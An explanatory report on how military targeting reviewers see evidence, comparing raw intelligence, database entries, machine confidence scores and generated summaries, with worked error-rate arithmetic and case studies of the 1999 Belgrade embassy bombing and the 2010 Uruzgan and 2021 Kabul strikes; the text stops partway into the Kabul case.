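# What Targeting Reviewers See: Underlying Intelligence, Machine Scores and Generated Summaries

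## How a target is reviewed, and what can reach the reviewer's screen

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, decide how to attack it and check the result. Analysts gather and sort information, and someone proposes a person or an object for attack, which is called a target nomination. Other people, here called reviewers, must accept or reject the nomination before a strike. They may be analysts, targeting officers, lawyers or commanders. Software now does part of the sorting and, in some armed forces, part of the proposing. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes systems that combine intelligence, nominate targets and rank them faster than anyone can question the result.

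A reviewer can refuse a nomination only if they can find grounds to do so. Some reviewers see the intercepted call or the aerial video, while others see only one word, a number or a paragraph.

The fullest public account of the steps is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), which binds the armed forces but not the CIA. This internal instruction appeared online, unredacted, after the 2016 election, and the Joint Staff denied releasing it, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*. The Joint Chiefs' *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the wider doctrine and is still the latest public edition. The Pentagon revised it in September 2024 and April 2026 but published neither version, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Bloomberg's journalists had read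 the newer one. This section therefore describes written procedure, which is partly superseded and mostly American because other great powers publish less.

### From collection to approval

In an invented example, an army suspects that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds rockets. An antenna picks up a phone call in which a man mentions "the goods" (signals intelligence). A satellite photographs lorries at the loading door, or a drone films the yard for hours (imagery). An informant tells his handler that he saw crates, and the handler records this in a source report (human intelligence). All of this is underlying intelligence, and each kind can mislead. "The goods" may be flour, the photograph shows the roof but not what is under it, and the informant may be repeating gossip.

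Few people further along the chain handle this material in its original form. A linguist translates the call, an imagery analyst writes a sentence about the lorries, and a program tags the vehicles. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence institute, explains that nobody could clean so much sensor data by hand, so pattern-recognition models pick out people, vehicles or rocket launches and convert them into common formats. The result is a processed record, meaning an entry, label or written assessment that a person or program has drawn from the underlying intelligence.

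The United States keeps its processed records on potential targets mainly in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s. Each entry holds an identifier, a location, a code for the target's function and a series of written remarks. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, every remark opens with a "date of last information", defined as the date on which someone created or revised the remark. By that definition, a remark typed yesterday from a five-year-old photograph carries yesterday's date. Every remark also has a confidence level, which the system sets to "Truth Cannot Be Judged" if the analyst does not pick one. A later reader therefore cannot tell whether the analyst weighed the evidence and could not judge it or never chose a level.

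Any American command, service or agency may then nominate the warehouse. Staff build its target file (the manuals call it an electronic target folder), which gives the warehouse's identity, location and function, its value to the enemy, the expected effect of a strike, and the sources. Video and other material that the database cannot hold must go into the folder so that outside agencies can review it thoroughly. This rule concerns provenance, the record of the source and date behind each statement. The file also goes through a separate check within the command, and weak files are returned with comments. American manuals call this first proposal a "target development nomination" and use "target nomination" for a later step, when staff pick already accepted targets for a given period of operations.

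Target vetting checks whether the intelligence is accurate. The command sends the file to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (imagery and maps) and the National Security Agency (intercepts). Each reviews nine elements, including location, function and sourcing, and votes to concur, concur with comments, nonconcur or abstain. Agencies vote only within their own discipline, and one that has no reporting of its own on the warehouse must abstain and say so. A result with no objections can therefore mean that one agency concurred and three abstained. If an agency never answers, staff may not record that as an abstention and must tell the commander that no vote arrived. The normal timetable is ten working days for about 20 targets, or 48 hours if the command can justify the urgency.

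The 2016 instruction lets commanders skip vetting but advises against it. The 2018 doctrine goes further and calls vetting optional, reserving it for targets that have a high risk of being mischaracterised or may have both civilian and military uses, because vetting every target would exhaust the agencies. Even when a target is vetted, a vote against it does not bind the commander. The April 2026 revision leaves vetting optional, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, although one former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip vetting for attacks planned for the first day of a campaign.

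Target validation checks whether a strike would be lawful and would serve the commander's purpose. A legal adviser gives an opinion on the law of war, which requires attackers to verify their targets, and on the rules of engagement, the orders on when force is permitted. A senior officer then decides. A candidate that fails may be moved to the no-strike list, the register of protected places such as schools, hospitals and embassies. Certified staff separately estimate the harm a given weapon would do to nearby civilians, and cases above a set level go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. British doctrine adds a policy adviser. In Summers's account, the lawyer advises on whether the military could strike, and the policy adviser on whether it should.

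Neither adviser's job is to check whether the rockets exist, so a lawyer who accepts the description "rocket store" can reason correctly from a false premise.

The commander approves targets by signing a ranked list. The files are long by this point, and under the 2018 doctrine staff should condense each folder into a short target brief. A commander who reads only the brief is following ordinary procedure, which predates software that can write summaries. Commands also set a maximum age for the intelligence behind a listed target. Once the intelligence is older than that, the target should come off the list and be vetted again.

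The full sequence applies to targets planned in advance. Clearly military units and equipment need no vetting. Targets that appear during current operations, usually within a 24-hour cycle, go through a shorter version. The 2016 instruction acknowledges that crisis operations may strike targets that nobody has developed to standard or vetted.

### What each display lets a reviewer refuse

Grounds for rejection are the facts a reviewer could cite for refusing a target. Five are common: the target is not who or what the file claims, the information is out of date, civilians use the place, the source is weak, and the strike would harm too many civilians for what it would achieve.

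A reviewer may see the underlying intelligence or a database entry, as above, or something less detailed, such as a label, a confidence score or a generated summary. A label is a category attached to a person or object, such as "naval facility". A confidence score is a number by which software ranks how well a case fits a category such as "militant". The score is a probability only if someone has checked that, for example, about nine in ten of the cases scored 0.9 turn out to be correct. A generated summary is text that software writes to condense underlying intelligence. The table assumes that the reviewer has only one of these displays.

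| Display | Wrong identity | Outdated information | Civilian use | Weak source | Excessive civilian harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying intelligence | Yes: the reviewer can compare voice, face or address with the claim | Yes, if each item shows its own date | Yes, if someone collected at the right time and place | Yes: who said it, and how they knew | In part: it shows who is nearby, but not what the weapon would do |
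| Database entry | Only through a clash with another record | Only if it dates the source and not just the last edit | Only if someone recorded it | Only if it cites its sources | Only if someone noted what stands nearby |
| Label | No | No | Only if the label itself names a protected use | No | No |
| Confidence score | No | No | No | No | No |
| Generated summary | Only if the software kept the conflicting detail | Only if it carried the dates over | Only if the software kept the signs of it | Only if it says who reported what | Only if it includes an estimate |

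A low score is a reason for doubt, but it gives the reviewer no fact about the warehouse to check, dispute or pass to someone else. A score of 0.6 looks the same whether the problem is an old photograph or a common surname.

Each "only if" in the other rows marks a choice someone made before the review began. If the analyst who wrote the entry did not think the playground was worth mentioning, a reviewer who reads only the entry will not know it is there. Underlying intelligence also depends on earlier choices, such as where to point the camera, but on fewer of them. Civilian harm depends on the weapon and the time of the strike as well as on the target, so even a reviewer with the raw video needs a separate estimate of it.

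### Three reasons why the evidence does not arrive

Reviewers who lack the underlying intelligence lack it for different reasons, and the remedies do not carry over from one to another.

Some reviewers are not cleared to see all the intelligence behind a target. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, a target product takes its classification from its most sensitive source. The instruction also tells producers to aim for the lowest proper classification, so that allies can read the product. Together, these rules encourage producers to remove sensitive material. An allied officer, or a lawyer outside the interception programme, may then read a conclusion without being allowed to see the intelligence behind it.

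In other cases reviewers are cleared to see the intelligence, but the systems that hold it aren't connected to theirs. At least two American systems in which analysts record remarks on imagery have historically had no link to the authoritative targeting database, people familiar with them told the Los Angeles Times, and one such remark went unseen before the strike on a school at Minab in 2026. The April 2026 doctrine describes the general problem: "no single interoperable solution has emerged or been established". A replacement for MIDB is running alongside it, years behind schedule. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that staff used to move detections by hand through "about eight or nine systems". *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes him on the software that replaced this process. More software can help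 reviewers here if it transfers the evidence along with the detections.

Some reviewers could open everything but don't have time. The RUSI commentary lists pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue, among the likely causes of hurried checks. Under the newest American doctrine, AI is expected to "increase the tempo of operations", according to Bloomberg. A faster tempo cannot give reviewers more time per case unless their number also grows.

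To examine the underlying intelligence, a reviewer needs a system connected to the databases that hold it, enough time to read it, and clearance to see it. Connecting every database does not help a reviewer who has twenty seconds, and a lawyer cleared only for the summary cannot use extra hours to read further. An official who says reviewers "have access" to the intelligence may mean any one of these conditions or all three.

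### The case for summaries

It would be easy to conclude that every reviewer should see everything. That is wrong, for at least three reasons.

Surveillance produces more video than a reviewer can watch. A drone that films a yard for a week records 168 hours, and watching all of it to approve or refuse one warehouse as a target would take a month of working days. Somebody or something therefore has to choose the few minutes that the reviewer sees. According to the unpublished 2026 doctrine, algorithms can take in and analyse intelligence "at a scale and speed far exceeding human capacity", which nobody seriously disputes. Software may also notice what a tired analyst would miss. A further hope expressed in the doctrine is that software will compare data from several platforms to see whether they corroborate one another.

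Summaries also help protect sources. An informant's exact words, with the date and the room in which he heard them, can identify him to anyone who obtains the file. A summary such as "a source with direct access reported crates in the building" keeps him safer and lets people without the highest clearance join the review. Several reviewers with slightly less detail may catch more mistakes than one reviewer with all of it.

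The third reason is that interpreting raw intelligence takes skill. A radar image means little to a lawyer, and an intercept in dialect, full of nicknames, means little to a commander who does not speak the language. The American military lets only certified analysts enter precise aimpoint coordinates in its database, because measuring them from imagery is a specialized skill. An untrained viewer may well judge less accurately from raw footage than from a trained analyst's paragraph, and may be more confident in that judgment.

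These arguments support condensing the intelligence, but they don't show that the originals can be discarded. The target brief in the 2018 doctrine condenses a folder that still exists and lists its sources, and a commander with doubts can ask to see it. A summary works like an index if it names its sources, gives their dates and lets the reader open the originals. Otherwise, the reader must trust the writer on the points in the table. RUSI says a commander must understand the logic and evidence behind a recommendation, whether an analyst or a model produced it, and that another kind of intelligence should confirm the identification unless the model is close to certain.

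### A thousand nominations

To see how much the display can matter, suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. Its precision, the share of nominations that are correct, is 90%.

The first reviewer has only a confidence score, which is the same for every case. When told to be strict, this reviewer rejects 100 of the 1,000 nominations. Since nothing distinguishes them, the choice is random, and on average it removes 10 wrong targets and 90 sound ones. That leaves 90 wrong targets among 900, which is still 10%. Rejecting 500 would reduce the number of strikes, but each would still be as likely to be a mistake.

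The second reviewer reads the files, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound targets. This removes 60 of the 100 wrong nominations and 45 of the 900 sound ones. Of the 895 that remain, 40 are wrong, or 4.5%.

The general rule is short. Let *e* be the share of nominations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of sound ones that the reviewer rejects. The error rate among approved targets is then

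*e*(1 − *c*) ÷ (*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)).

When *c* equals *f*, this reduces to *e*, and the review changes only the number of strikes. A review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer rejects wrong targets at a higher rate than sound ones, which requires something on the screen to differ between the two.

Reviewing 1,000 nominations takes 5.6 hours at 20 seconds each, a day's work for one person. At 20 minutes each, it takes 333 hours, about 42 eight-hour days for one reviewer or a little over four days for ten. The second reviewer removes 50 more errors than the first but spends about 328 more hours, or between six and seven hours of reading for each extra error caught. American vetting covers about 20 targets a session, so it would need 50 sessions for the same 1,000 nominations. A commander may also mind losing the 45 sound targets, some of which could be rockets that someone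 will now fire.

Real scores vary, and a good one is useful. Suppose the software gives a low score to 200 of the 1,000 nominations, and those 200 include 60 of the 100 errors. A reviewer who rejects everything with a low score leaves 40 errors in 800, or 5%, which is almost as good as reading the files and takes almost no time. But this gain comes from the score, and a programmer could have set the same cut-off in advance without a reviewer. RUSI makes the related point that a model returns a likelihood and an army chooses the threshold above which it will strike. A high threshold spares civilians from mistaken identity, while a low one can make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. A reviewer who sees only scores can only move that threshold case by case, probably less consistently than the program would.

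Moving it does nothing about the 40 errors that scored well. They look the same on the screen as the 760 sound targets, and a reviewer can identify them only with evidence that the score does not include. If a reviewer reads those 800 files with the same skill as before, 16 errors remain among 738 approved targets, or 2.2%. That figure assumes that the reviewer and the software make different mistakes. If the newest photograph in the file misled the software, the reviewer will probably catch far fewer than 60% of the errors, however many minutes each file gets.

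## The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999: database checks that repeated one error

A reviewer who relies on the same faulty information as the person who nominated the target will probably miss the mistake. This happened in Belgrade in 1999, when a person, not a program, nominated the target. NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over its repression of Kosovo. On the night of 7 May, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy, killing three journalists: Shao Yunhuan, Xu Xinghu and Zhu Ying. *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000), a briefing for the US Congress, puts the number of injured at 27.

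The bombs landed where the planners had aimed them, but Washington said the planners had chosen the wrong building and had meant to hit the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement (FDSP), which bought equipment for the Yugoslav military. Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering explained the error to the Chinese government in June (*Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, 1999), and CIA Director George Tenet told Congress much the same in July (*DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999). The two accounts should not count as independent evidence, because John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, who testified beside Tenet, said he was working from "the same evidentiary base" as Pickering. The House intelligence committee did some checking of its own, reading the original targeting documents and interviewing officers involved.

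### From a street address to coordinates

In March 1999 the military was looking for more targets because the bombing had not made Yugoslavia give way as quickly as planners had hoped. The CIA usually advised on which kinds of target mattered, but this time it put together a whole nomination, including the coordinates. Tenet said it was the only target the agency nominated. According to a New York Times investigation of April 2000, which the media watchdog FAIR summarised in *new york times reports on embassy bombing investigation*, the work came from a small office that tracked the spread of missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and had no experience of targeting.

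The CIA had the directorate's street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates. An intelligence officer consulted two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of them marked the FDSP, so the officer estimated its position in three steps:

1. On the 1997 map, the officer found three buildings whose addresses were known: the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the Serbian Socialist Party headquarters. All stood about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti.
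2. The officer drew parallel lines running through those addresses and across Bulevar Umetnosti.
3. Where each line crossed the boulevard, the officer assumed that the house numbers matched those on the known street.

This method works only if parallel streets share a numbering pattern, keep odd and even numbers on the same sides, and continue the sequence when a street changes its name. Pickering said some of these assumptions were wrong but did not say which. The estimated location was the Chinese embassy, on a side street about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

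The US Army teaches the technique for finding distant points on the ground. A patrol that arrives 300 metres from its destination can look around and correct the error, but a bomb guided to coordinates cannot.

The CIA reviewed the nomination in three meetings. According to Tenet, nobody in those meetings explained or questioned how the officer had found the building, and the file went forward with no warning about the location. Coordinates look equally exact whether someone has surveyed a building or guessed its location from hotel addresses. Hamre said that the military would not have carried out the strike if the file had recorded the officer's method.

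### What each check consulted

The military then checked the target several times.

- **Satellite images.** Analysts looked for signs of a protected building and saw no flags, seals or markings. An image cannot show who occupies an unmarked office block, but it can show what kind of building it is. A senior intelligence official told the New York Times that any imagery expert should have seen that this one did not look like a warehouse or a Serbian government building.
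- **The no-strike databases.** Staff entered the coordinates to see whether an embassy, hospital, school or place of worship stood nearby. Every database still had the Chinese embassy in Old Belgrade, about four miles away, which it had left in 1996. The search found no conflict.
- **The coordinates.** US European Command, which oversaw the operation, compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those that an analyst at the government mapping agency had put into the database. They matched.
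- **Civilian harm.** Planners noticed a sports facility close by and chose midnight partly so that it would be empty. For the location of embassies and other sensitive sites, they depended on the databases that had already missed this one.
- **The Pentagon.** Pickering said that a review there found nothing that the European one had missed. Hamre told Congress that the review that should have taken place in Washington did not occur. The CIA had sent the file to the Pentagon and to its own representative at European Command at the same time, and when it came back from Europe looking complete, staff took it at face value.

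Allied reviewers had even less information. General Jean-Pierre Kelche, France's chief of defence staff, told the New York Times that he had raised no objection because he understood the target to be an arms store. Even the building the CIA meant to hit was an office headquarters, not an arms store.

Throughout, reviewers asked whether the FDSP was a lawful target, how its loss would affect the war and how to limit the damage around it. Hamre said that the approval process did not normally ask whether the coordinates were right. Tenet said that everybody assumed someone else would check.

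### Why agreement looked like confirmation

Tenet called the comparison of coordinates "a circular process". A check is circular when it tests a claim against a record derived from that same claim. The target sheet and the database would have matched wherever the officer had placed the FDSP headquarters.

The no-strike databases had a different fault. Pickering said their compilers had not built them independently, so the outdated address passed from one to another. The databases' agreement that the embassy was in Old Belgrade did not corroborate the location, because they all repeated one old entry.

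That entry was not fully separate from the nomination. The 1997 government map also placed the embassy in Old Belgrade, and it showed an unidentified building on the embassy's real site. Tenet told Congress that a map reflects the database behind it. The same gap in the data therefore let the officer mistake the building for the FDSP and later let the no-strike check clear it.

Invented figures can illustrate how copying between databases makes their checks less effective. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed locations are wrong, and each database has an 80% chance of catching a wrong location and never rejects a right one.

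| Check | Wrong locations still approved | Share of approved locations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Circular comparison | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| One separately sourced database | 20 of 920 | 2.2% |
| That database and two copies of it | 20 of 920 | 2.2% |
| Three databases with unrelated errors | about 1 of 901 | 0.09% |

The last two rows look the same to a reviewer, who in both cases sees three databases and no conflict. The reviewer can tell them apart only by knowing where each database got its information. A check adds information only if its source could have been right where the nomination's source was wrong, and a second check adds more only if it could have been right where the first was wrong.

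The embassy's address was in the phone book and on the diplomatic list, American officials had visited the building, and a 1997 intelligence report gave the correct address in passing. Nobody consulted these sources because nobody was looking for the embassy. Tenet argued that no one assembling this file would reasonably have asked where the embassy was. That is fair, but a reviewer who knew the city could have identified the building from the picture without first suspecting it was an embassy.

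A correct no-strike list would have stopped this strike, but it would not have corrected the estimate of the target's location. If the lines on the map had led to an ordinary office block, checking even a perfect list would not have revealed the error.

Past success made people less inclined to ask questions. Pickering said that staff trusted their procedures because they had located so many targets correctly, and Hamre put the success rate at 99.9%. Those successes did not test the street-numbering method, which the Americans used only this once.

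The databases were out of date partly because analysts built them to catalogue targets. Military sites came first because they endangered American forces, so embassies got little attention. Tenet also admitted that managers often cut database work first when resources were tight. The main database, the MIDB, was still in use in 2026.

### The officer who doubted the location

One man had an independent source, his own memory. According to Dejevsky (2000), in *CIA sacks officer over China embassy bombing*, he was on loan to the CIA from another agency and knew Belgrade personally. Targeting was not his job, but he heard of the nomination by chance and remembered seeing information, a few years earlier, that put the FDSP headquarters a block away.

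On 4 May he telephoned the officer in Naples who was responsible for the target and told him so. That evening he found information that supported his memory. According to FAIR's summary of the New York Times report, the mapping agency also gave him six more images of the building, which convinced him that it was not the FDSP. He then left for two days of training without passing this on. He did not yet know that the building was on the strike list, according to Tenet.

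He learned on the afternoon of 7 May that the strike would take place that night. He could not reach his first contact, so he told another officer in Naples, who said the bomber was already on its way.

Hamre testified that headquarters staff had authority to stop a strike when new evidence conflicted with the plan, and that they had used it several times during the campaign. They did not use it here because officers in Naples, by their own account, understood the caller to mean that the building might not be the FDSP's headquarters but still belonged to the FDSP, which would have made it a lawful target. Mistaken identity was a valid reason to reject the target, but the caller could not say what the building actually was. To someone who already believed the file, his objection could sound like a minor dispute over the building's label.

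Neither he nor the people he spoke to took the doubt to a senior officer. Questions released with *IG Investigation of Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) show that the CIA's accountability board was still asking why in October 1999. Tenet later commended the officer. Julian Dixon, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said that even if the calls had stopped the bombing, they would not have shown that the system worked.

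### China's rejection and the claim of a deliberate strike

China did not accept this explanation. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) lists five objections: the United States must have known where the embassy was; it knew the layout of foreign missions in Belgrade; using an army field technique to find a bombing target made no sense; the American databases were updated often and kept targets separate from protected sites; and it was inconceivable that every review had failed.

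In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers, according to Dejevsky. The ministry put the number of officers punished at eight in *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000). It again rejected the findings and added that the two buildings looked completely different.

This last objection is China's strongest, since an American official had told the New York Times something close to it. The claim that Washington must have known is weaker than it sounds, because Washington admitted that some of its staff knew the embassy's address. The dispute is over whether the people choosing targets knew it too.

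In 1999, the London Observer and the Danish newspaper Politiken reported that the United States had bombed the embassy on purpose after finding that it was transmitting radio signals for the Yugoslav army. They cited unnamed NATO officers, most of them European. NATO denied the accusation. According to In These Times, a New York Times editor called the Observer article "not terribly well-sourced". In Salon's *A "boneheaded" bombing* (2000), the defence analyst William Arkin said that someone at the CIA had misread a map. FAIR objected that Arkin had interviewed only American officers about an accusation that came from Europeans.

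The New York Times then interviewed more than 30 officials in Washington and Europe and found no evidence that the bombing was deliberate, although its article identified none of its unnamed sources as European. Pickering replied that the United States needed China's support in the UN Security Council to end the war, and that some of the database errors went back to 1997, before anyone could have planned to exploit them.

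Neither side has published conclusive proof. The American account comes from the government that dropped the bombs, and the accusation comes from sources whom only the two newspapers can question. A lawsuit by a CIA operative whom the agency had disciplined adds some weight to the American account. He had reason to embarrass the agency, but according to the Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable* (2001), he complained that his boss could have prevented the bombing by asking people who knew Belgrade at first hand. He was alleging carelessness, which fits the official account.

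The United States paid China $4.5 million for the dead and injured and agreed to pay $28 million for the damage to the embassy.

### What the Americans changed

Defense Secretary William Cohen at first blamed "an outdated map", according to USINFO's *Cohen Briefing on Chinese Embassy Bombing*, but Tenet later told Congress that people had made too much of the map. Most of the fixes were to the data. Government agencies would have to report whenever a foreign embassy moved or opened, and the Defense Intelligence Agency and the mapping agency set up faster procedures for urgent corrections. In future wars the United States would also ask other governments where their buildings were.

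Hamre also promised that files for targets in cities would have to state how analysts had found the location and how confident they were in it. Tenet wanted the CIA's station chief, the defence attaché and others who knew the city to review and sign each file. Hamre supported the idea but warned that it would not work for every target in a big war. He said the military had processed 2,000 strikes a night in the 1991 war against Iraq.

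## Uruzgan 2010 and Kabul 2021: strikes where the video was available

The people who approved the Belgrade strike worked from coordinates, databases and satellite images. Live video did not prevent mistakes in two later American strikes in Afghanistan. In the southern province of Uruzgan on 21 February 2010, and in Kabul on 29 August 2021, American personnel followed vehicles on drone video for hours, concluded that the people inside were about to attack, and killed civilians. In both cases people, not software, picked out the vehicles and interpreted the video.

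Far more is public about the Uruzgan strike than about the Kabul strike, because the full Kabul report is still classified. Major General Timothy McHale's Army investigation of Uruzgan is about 2,000 pages long and includes 57 interviews. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) reproduces the official transcript of the radio and cockpit conversations, which the Los Angeles Times obtained through a freedom-of-information request. Holder's *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (2021) and the geographer Derek Gregory's *Under Afghan Skies (3)* both examine these documents closely.

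### Three vehicles near Khod

At three in the morning a US special forces team landed near the village of Khod with 30 Afghan soldiers and police to look for a Taliban explosives factory. The village was deserted, and intercepted radio calls urged fighters to gather for an attack. The crew of an AC-130 gunship saw vehicles a few miles to the north, driving towards Khod. Only their location connected them to the calls. At 04:55 the team's air controller, who spoke to aircraft on behalf of the ground commander, nevertheless told the gunship crew that "those vehicles are bad" and that they would have to work on getting enough to engage.

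He lacked a legal basis for a strike. The rules of engagement allowed one on people who showed "hostile intent", meaning a threat of imminent force, though under the rules imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". They also required "positive identification", which meant reasonable certainty that the target was a legitimate military one. On the radio that night, people used "positive identification" to mean that someone had spotted a weapon, a misuse that McHale later criticised. The gunship's cameras could not make out weapons, so a Predator drone with a better camera took over. Its crew spent the next three and a half hours trying to see whether the passengers were armed, which is a narrower question than who they were.

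Holder argues that the narrow question shaped how the crew read everything else. When the sensor operator noticed cold patches on the passengers' chests in the infrared picture, the pilot said that Afghans wrapped their weapons in their clothes so that nobody could identify them. The crew then treated the lack of a visible rifle as evidence that the men were hiding rifles. They also took the passengers' stop for dawn prayers as a sign that they were Taliban. According to Holder, nobody in the crew or on the ground team raised the possibility that these were not fighters. He admits that one incident cannot show how common this is.

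### From "children" to "adolescents"

The video reached the ground commander only as words, through a chain of people:

1. The drone sent its video to its crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada (a pilot, a sensor operator and a mission coordinator) and to image analysts, known as screeners, at Hurlburt Field in Florida. The lead screener was a civilian contractor, as the Los Angeles Times (2011) reported.
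2. The screeners typed what they saw into a chat window that the crew could read.
3. The pilot passed reports by radio to the air controller at Khod.
4. The controller told the ground commander, an Army captain, who could not see the vehicles himself.
5. The commander, through the controller, directed two Kiowa helicopters, whose crews could not receive the drone's video either.

The table sets some of the screeners' messages, as Gregory gives them from McHale's papers, beside what the pilot passed on.

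| Time | The screeners' message | What the pilot told the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 05:34 to 05:38 | A possible weapon; then at least one child; then two children | A possible rifle and two possible children |
| 05:40 to 05:41 | A man helped a child into the back of a vehicle | "Potential use of human shields", after the crew thought they saw a scuffle |
| 07:10 | The vehicles seem to be leaving the area and are too far away to be flanking the troops | Nothing |

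The screeners had hedged about the rifle but not about the children. By the time both reports reached the controller, each was only "possible".

The sensor operator had doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour. The pilot had asked why the screener did not say "possible child", and why the screeners were so quick to call children but not a rifle. He told McHale that he used "possible" whenever the screeners called something the crew were unsure of. That habit is defensible, since he had not seen the children himself, but the controller had no way to know that the doubt was the pilot's and not the screeners'. An intelligence sergeant at a headquarters in Afghanistan later insisted that the screeners' reports were all "possible" before the strike, although the messages he read into the record did not contain the word. Gregory cautions that the sergeant may not have read them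 verbatim.

By 07:10 the vehicles had turned west, away from Khod. Two minutes earlier, the controller had asked whether they were trying to get round his team or avoid it, and the pilot had said he couldn't tell yet. The screeners now messaged that the vehicles seemed to be avoiding the team. The mission coordinator replied that they might still be flanking, and nobody told the controller that the analysts disagreed. The pilot defended this to McHale's team as "the most conservative call" because it protected the troops, but one of McHale's officers, a former brigade commander, had always taken "conservative" to mean not firing.

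At 07:38 the pilot reported 21 "military-aged males", no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator, without asking the screeners, suggested they were about 12, more like adolescents, and the pilot told the controller "early teens". The screeners then agreed to "adolescents" and soon reduced the number to one. The controller answered that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous, though nobody in that exchange had mentioned a child holding one. He said he would pass this to the ground commander. Holder observes that only the agreed description had changed in those two minutes.

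The new word, "adolescent," also meant different things to the people at each end of the radio. The ground commander told McHale that he worked with Afghan fighters as young as 12, so to him the word was hardly a reason to hold fire.

### What the commander and the helicopter crews believed

The ground commander came to believe that the vehicles carried only armed insurgents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). McHale blamed the drone crew most. Information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force "was ignored or downplayed", he wrote, and the crew's failure to pass on the screeners' assessments helped cause the strike.

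The commander also had reasons for attacking beyond the crew's reports. At 07:44 his team picked up another call for fighters to come together. Later intelligence suggested that a group to the north was trying to join one coming from the south, and his outposts reported women and children leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of a coming attack. He concluded from this that the vehicles were moving to surround him. Had he received a clear report that the vehicles were driving away with children aboard, he would have had to weigh it against this other evidence.

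The helicopter crews knew even less. The commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but the request reached the crews as a call from troops already in a fight. The crews' leader radioed that he was on his way to help against 35 to 50 Taliban and two or three trucks with heavy weapons. About an hour later, the drone pilot was still telling the controller that he had seen no heavy weapon. When the crews received clearance to fire, they heard about 21 men and at least three weapons, but nothing about adolescents.

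At 08:46 they destroyed all three vehicles. They stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children. American investigators counted 15 or 16 dead, and elders from the victims' villages counted 23. The passengers were unarmed. According to *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, they included students returning to university, men hoping to find work in Iran, and families on their way to see doctors or relatives.

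### Two officers and the same picture

The drone's video was also playing at two special forces headquarters, where officers could have compared it with the radio reports. At Kandahar it filled a giant screen. The captain on the night shift, three weeks into the job, told McHale that he "just monitored and saw what happened". At 05:34 the pilot relayed a report of one possible rifle. At 05:36 the captain's log recorded that surveillance had identified 43 to 55 people in two groups carrying weapons.

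Shortly after eight the day officer sent for the headquarters lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, who read printouts of the chat messages, watched the video and asked how far the vehicles were from the troops. A sergeant measured 12.8 km in a straight line (other accounts run from 11 to 21 km). Cowan advised that there were not enough grounds for a strike. He had seen nothing hostile in the video. The poor picture had led the drone crew to put the children's ages higher, but Cowan reasoned that if the screeners could recognise a child in it, the child must be fairly young.

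The headquarters decided to have other helicopters stop the vehicles and search them. The ground commander never learned of this. Officers believed he kept his satellite phone switched off to save its battery, so a message would have had to go by chat to Nevada and from there by radio to Khod. He said he had told Kandahar, between 08:20 and 08:30, that he was about to attack. The day officer said he would have stopped the strike if such a message had arrived. McHale's team could not settle the matter because its transcripts of the commander's pre-strike reports ended at 06:50.

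At Bagram, the next headquarters up, Colonel Gus Benton was watching the same video and telephoned Kandahar to press for a strike. He was certain that the vehicles were approaching Khod. An investigator later pointed out to him that a symbol in the corner of the picture showed which way they were heading, and Benton replied that he had missed it.

Cowan's example is weak evidence that reviewers should see the video, because Benton and the drone crew saw it too. Cowan asked someone to measure the distance, while Benton admitted that he had never consulted a map. The drone crew had the same messages from the screeners as Cowan, but he came to them fresh, and the crew had already spent nearly three hours looking for weapons. Cowan's own evidence was also mixed, since he testified that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat "at all times".

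The screeners were also unreliable at times. They noticed children whose presence the crew doubted, but they counted no women, and they agreed with the crew about weapons that did not exist. If the commander had read all their messages, he would have learned of two children and a retreating convoy, but he would also have read false reports of rifles.

### Kabul: eight hours behind one car

In late August 2021 the United States was evacuating people through Kabul airport. On 26 August a bombing there killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans, and intelligence indicated that more attacks were imminent. Officers were watching for a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city, and for a house they linked to the Islamic State. On the morning of 29 August they found a car that seemed to match. An American strike cell in Qatar followed it for eight hours, making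 one assumption after another, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who had worked for years for an American aid group. Nobody in the military knew that. Officials told the New York Times, in an investigation that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted, that they did not know who was driving when the drone fired. They had judged him by what he did that day:

- **A stop at a house.** Officials took it for a visit to an Islamic State safe house. It was the home of Ahmadi's boss, and he was collecting the boss's laptop.
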